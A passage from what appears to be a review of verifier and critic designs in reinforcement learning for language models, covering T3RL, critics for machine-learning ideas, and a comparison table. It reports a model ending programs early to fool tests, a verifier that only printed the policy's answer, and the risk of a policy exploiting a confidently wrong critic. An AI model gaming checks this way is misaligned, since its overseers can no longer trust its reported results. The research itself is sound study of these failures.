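Using a verifier can also be more efficient than sampling more unchecked answers. T3RL used 61% more tokens than TTRL when both sampled the same number of responses. But with 16 responses to TTRL's 64, it used 60% fewer tokens and still scored higher on AIME 2024 (20.0% compared with 15.8%).

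But a tool's output reveals little about an answer if the verifier doesn't use the tool to test it. When Liao and colleagues used a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters, it often copied the policy's answer into a program that only printed it. The program ran without errors and its output matched the answer, so a wrong response could get extra votes. Average accuracy was 14.3%, below the 15.7% for ordinary voting. Unlike the model that ended programs early to fool the tests in the programming tasks, the policy here didn't have to do anything to defeat the check.

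Some checks take too many resources to run on every case. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics on the results of about 26,500 real runs to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve it. The larger critic correctly predicted an improvement, a tie or a decline 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then used its confident predictions directly as rewards and tested uncertain cases with real runs, which allowed 2.75 times as many policy updates for the same verification budget.

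This approach leaves the critic unchecked when it is confidently wrong, and a policy can learn to produce those cases. Checking a small random sample of the confident cases too would be a sensible precaution, given how much Rentschler and Roberts gained from checking 1% of their prompts.

### The designs compared

The effects below come from different models and tests, so they don't rank the designs.

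| Design | Source of outside information | Share of cases checked | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-evaluation with some true answers | Answer key, shown to the evaluator | 1% or 10% of prompts | No late collapse, with a slight decline at 1% |
| TraPO | Answer key | 10% of problems | Close to training with all the labels |
| JURY-RL | Lean proofs of translated questions | The top answer to every question, with 53% rising to 71% confirmed | 0.9 to 2.8 points above voting, 1.0 to 2.3 above a judge |
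| T3RL | Python programs that a model writes | Every response | 1.5 to 2.9 points above TTRL |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert grades for proofs and analyses | A sample at first, none in the last two rounds | Full marks on five of six IMO 2025 problems |
| Nemotron at the IMO | Official graders, after the contest | None during the search | 30 of 42 points, against about 32 by its own estimate |
| Critics for machine-learning ideas | Results of real training runs | Cases where the critic is uncertain | 2.75 times as many updates for the same budget |
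| AudioRSI | Answer key | Every response | 76.1%, against 74.6% without the critic |
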